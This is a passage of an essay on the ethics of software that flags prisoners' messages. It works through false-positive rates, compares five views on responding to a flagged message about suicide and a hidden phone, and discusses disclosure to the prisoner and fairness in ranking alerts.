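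Suppose that 1,000 people in a prison each send two messages a day, and that a quarter of the prison's 876 incidents a year follow a message that hints at them. If the software flags 80 percent of those 219 messages and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others, staff will get about 3,800 flags a year. About 175 of these, or one in 22, will be correct, a much higher share than in the earlier example about planned crimes. Staff would get ten or eleven flags a day, so a 15-minute conversation about each would take less than three hours a day in total. If they instead put everyone flagged in a bare cell, about 21 people would suffer needlessly for each one at risk.

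The table shows what each of the five answers would probably recommend.

| Whose interests | The risk of self-harm | The phone | What to tell him |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institution's lawful purposes | Alert the staff responsible for preventing suicide | Report it to security staff | Whatever law and policy require |
| Public safety | Alert them at once | Report it, but weigh the danger of the phone against the danger of a search tonight | As much as possible without helping others evade monitoring |
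| The person in custody | Alert someone who can help him | Find out why he has it, and don't punish him because of this message | That software flagged the message, who read it and what happens next |
| Everyone affected | Alert staff under a rule published in advance | Remove it, but punish him only if he used it to harm or threaten someone | The rule beforehand, and the reason for the visit |
| No one | Send a person to him, then stop using the software | Give him a legal way to call his family in the evening | Everything |

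All five would send someone to see him quickly. Even a committed abolitionist who saw the alert would be unlikely to ignore it. They should also agree that the person who goes needs to read the message itself, because a summary such as "prisoner expresses distress, possible contraband" doesn't mention his children.

They disagree most about the phone. A security manager can fairly say that phones help people deal drugs and intimidate witnesses, and that an officer who learns of an offence can't ignore it. But if officers search the cell that night, they take away the call he was looking forward to and give him a punishment to worry about. By morning the rest of the wing will know what happened after he wrote that he couldn't go on. The next man who feels that way may not tell anyone, which is bad for public safety as well as for him.

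Ignoring the phone would also be a mistake, even for someone who cares only about this man. Prisoners sometimes force others to hide phones for them. If that is why he is desperate, he needs protection from the phone's owner, and losing the phone in a search could put him in debt to someone violent. Whoever visits him should ask about the phone before anyone searches the cell.

A workable rule would send the whole alert first to a named manager on duty, who would make sure someone sees him within the hour. In England and Wales, staff can then open a support plan known as ACCT, short for Assessment, Care in Custody and Teamwork. The manager would decide with security staff when to remove the phone, and nobody would use the message to discipline him unless it showed a threat to another person. The supplier's analysts and the police would not see it in the meantime.

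People would gain little by adding a line about suicide to every message that mentions a phone, though security staff might worry that they would do this. An officer would visit them and the prison would still take the phone, so someone who wanted to keep a phone would do better not to mention it.

There is less disagreement than it seems about what to tell the prisoner. The Prison Reform Trust wants prisons to tell people, in simple language, when an algorithm contributes to a decision about them. A prison may have good reason not to reveal which phrases suggest a hidden phone, but it has no such reason to hide that it looks for signs of suicide. If the officer pretends that she happened to be passing, he will probably guess the truth and trust her less. She could say that software flagged his message and that she came to see how he was. If it turns out that his message was about the kitchen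 job, the prison should delete the alert so that it doesn't reach his parole dossier.

On some nights there will be more alerts than staff can answer. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on randomness in algorithmic decisions, draws on the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The man who seems closest to suicide has the strongest claim and should come first. But if staff always follow the software's ranking, even when the scores are nearly equal, a man whose blunt or badly translated messages score slightly too low will come last every time, in every prison that uses the same model. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would give him a chance, though having another officer on duty would be much better.
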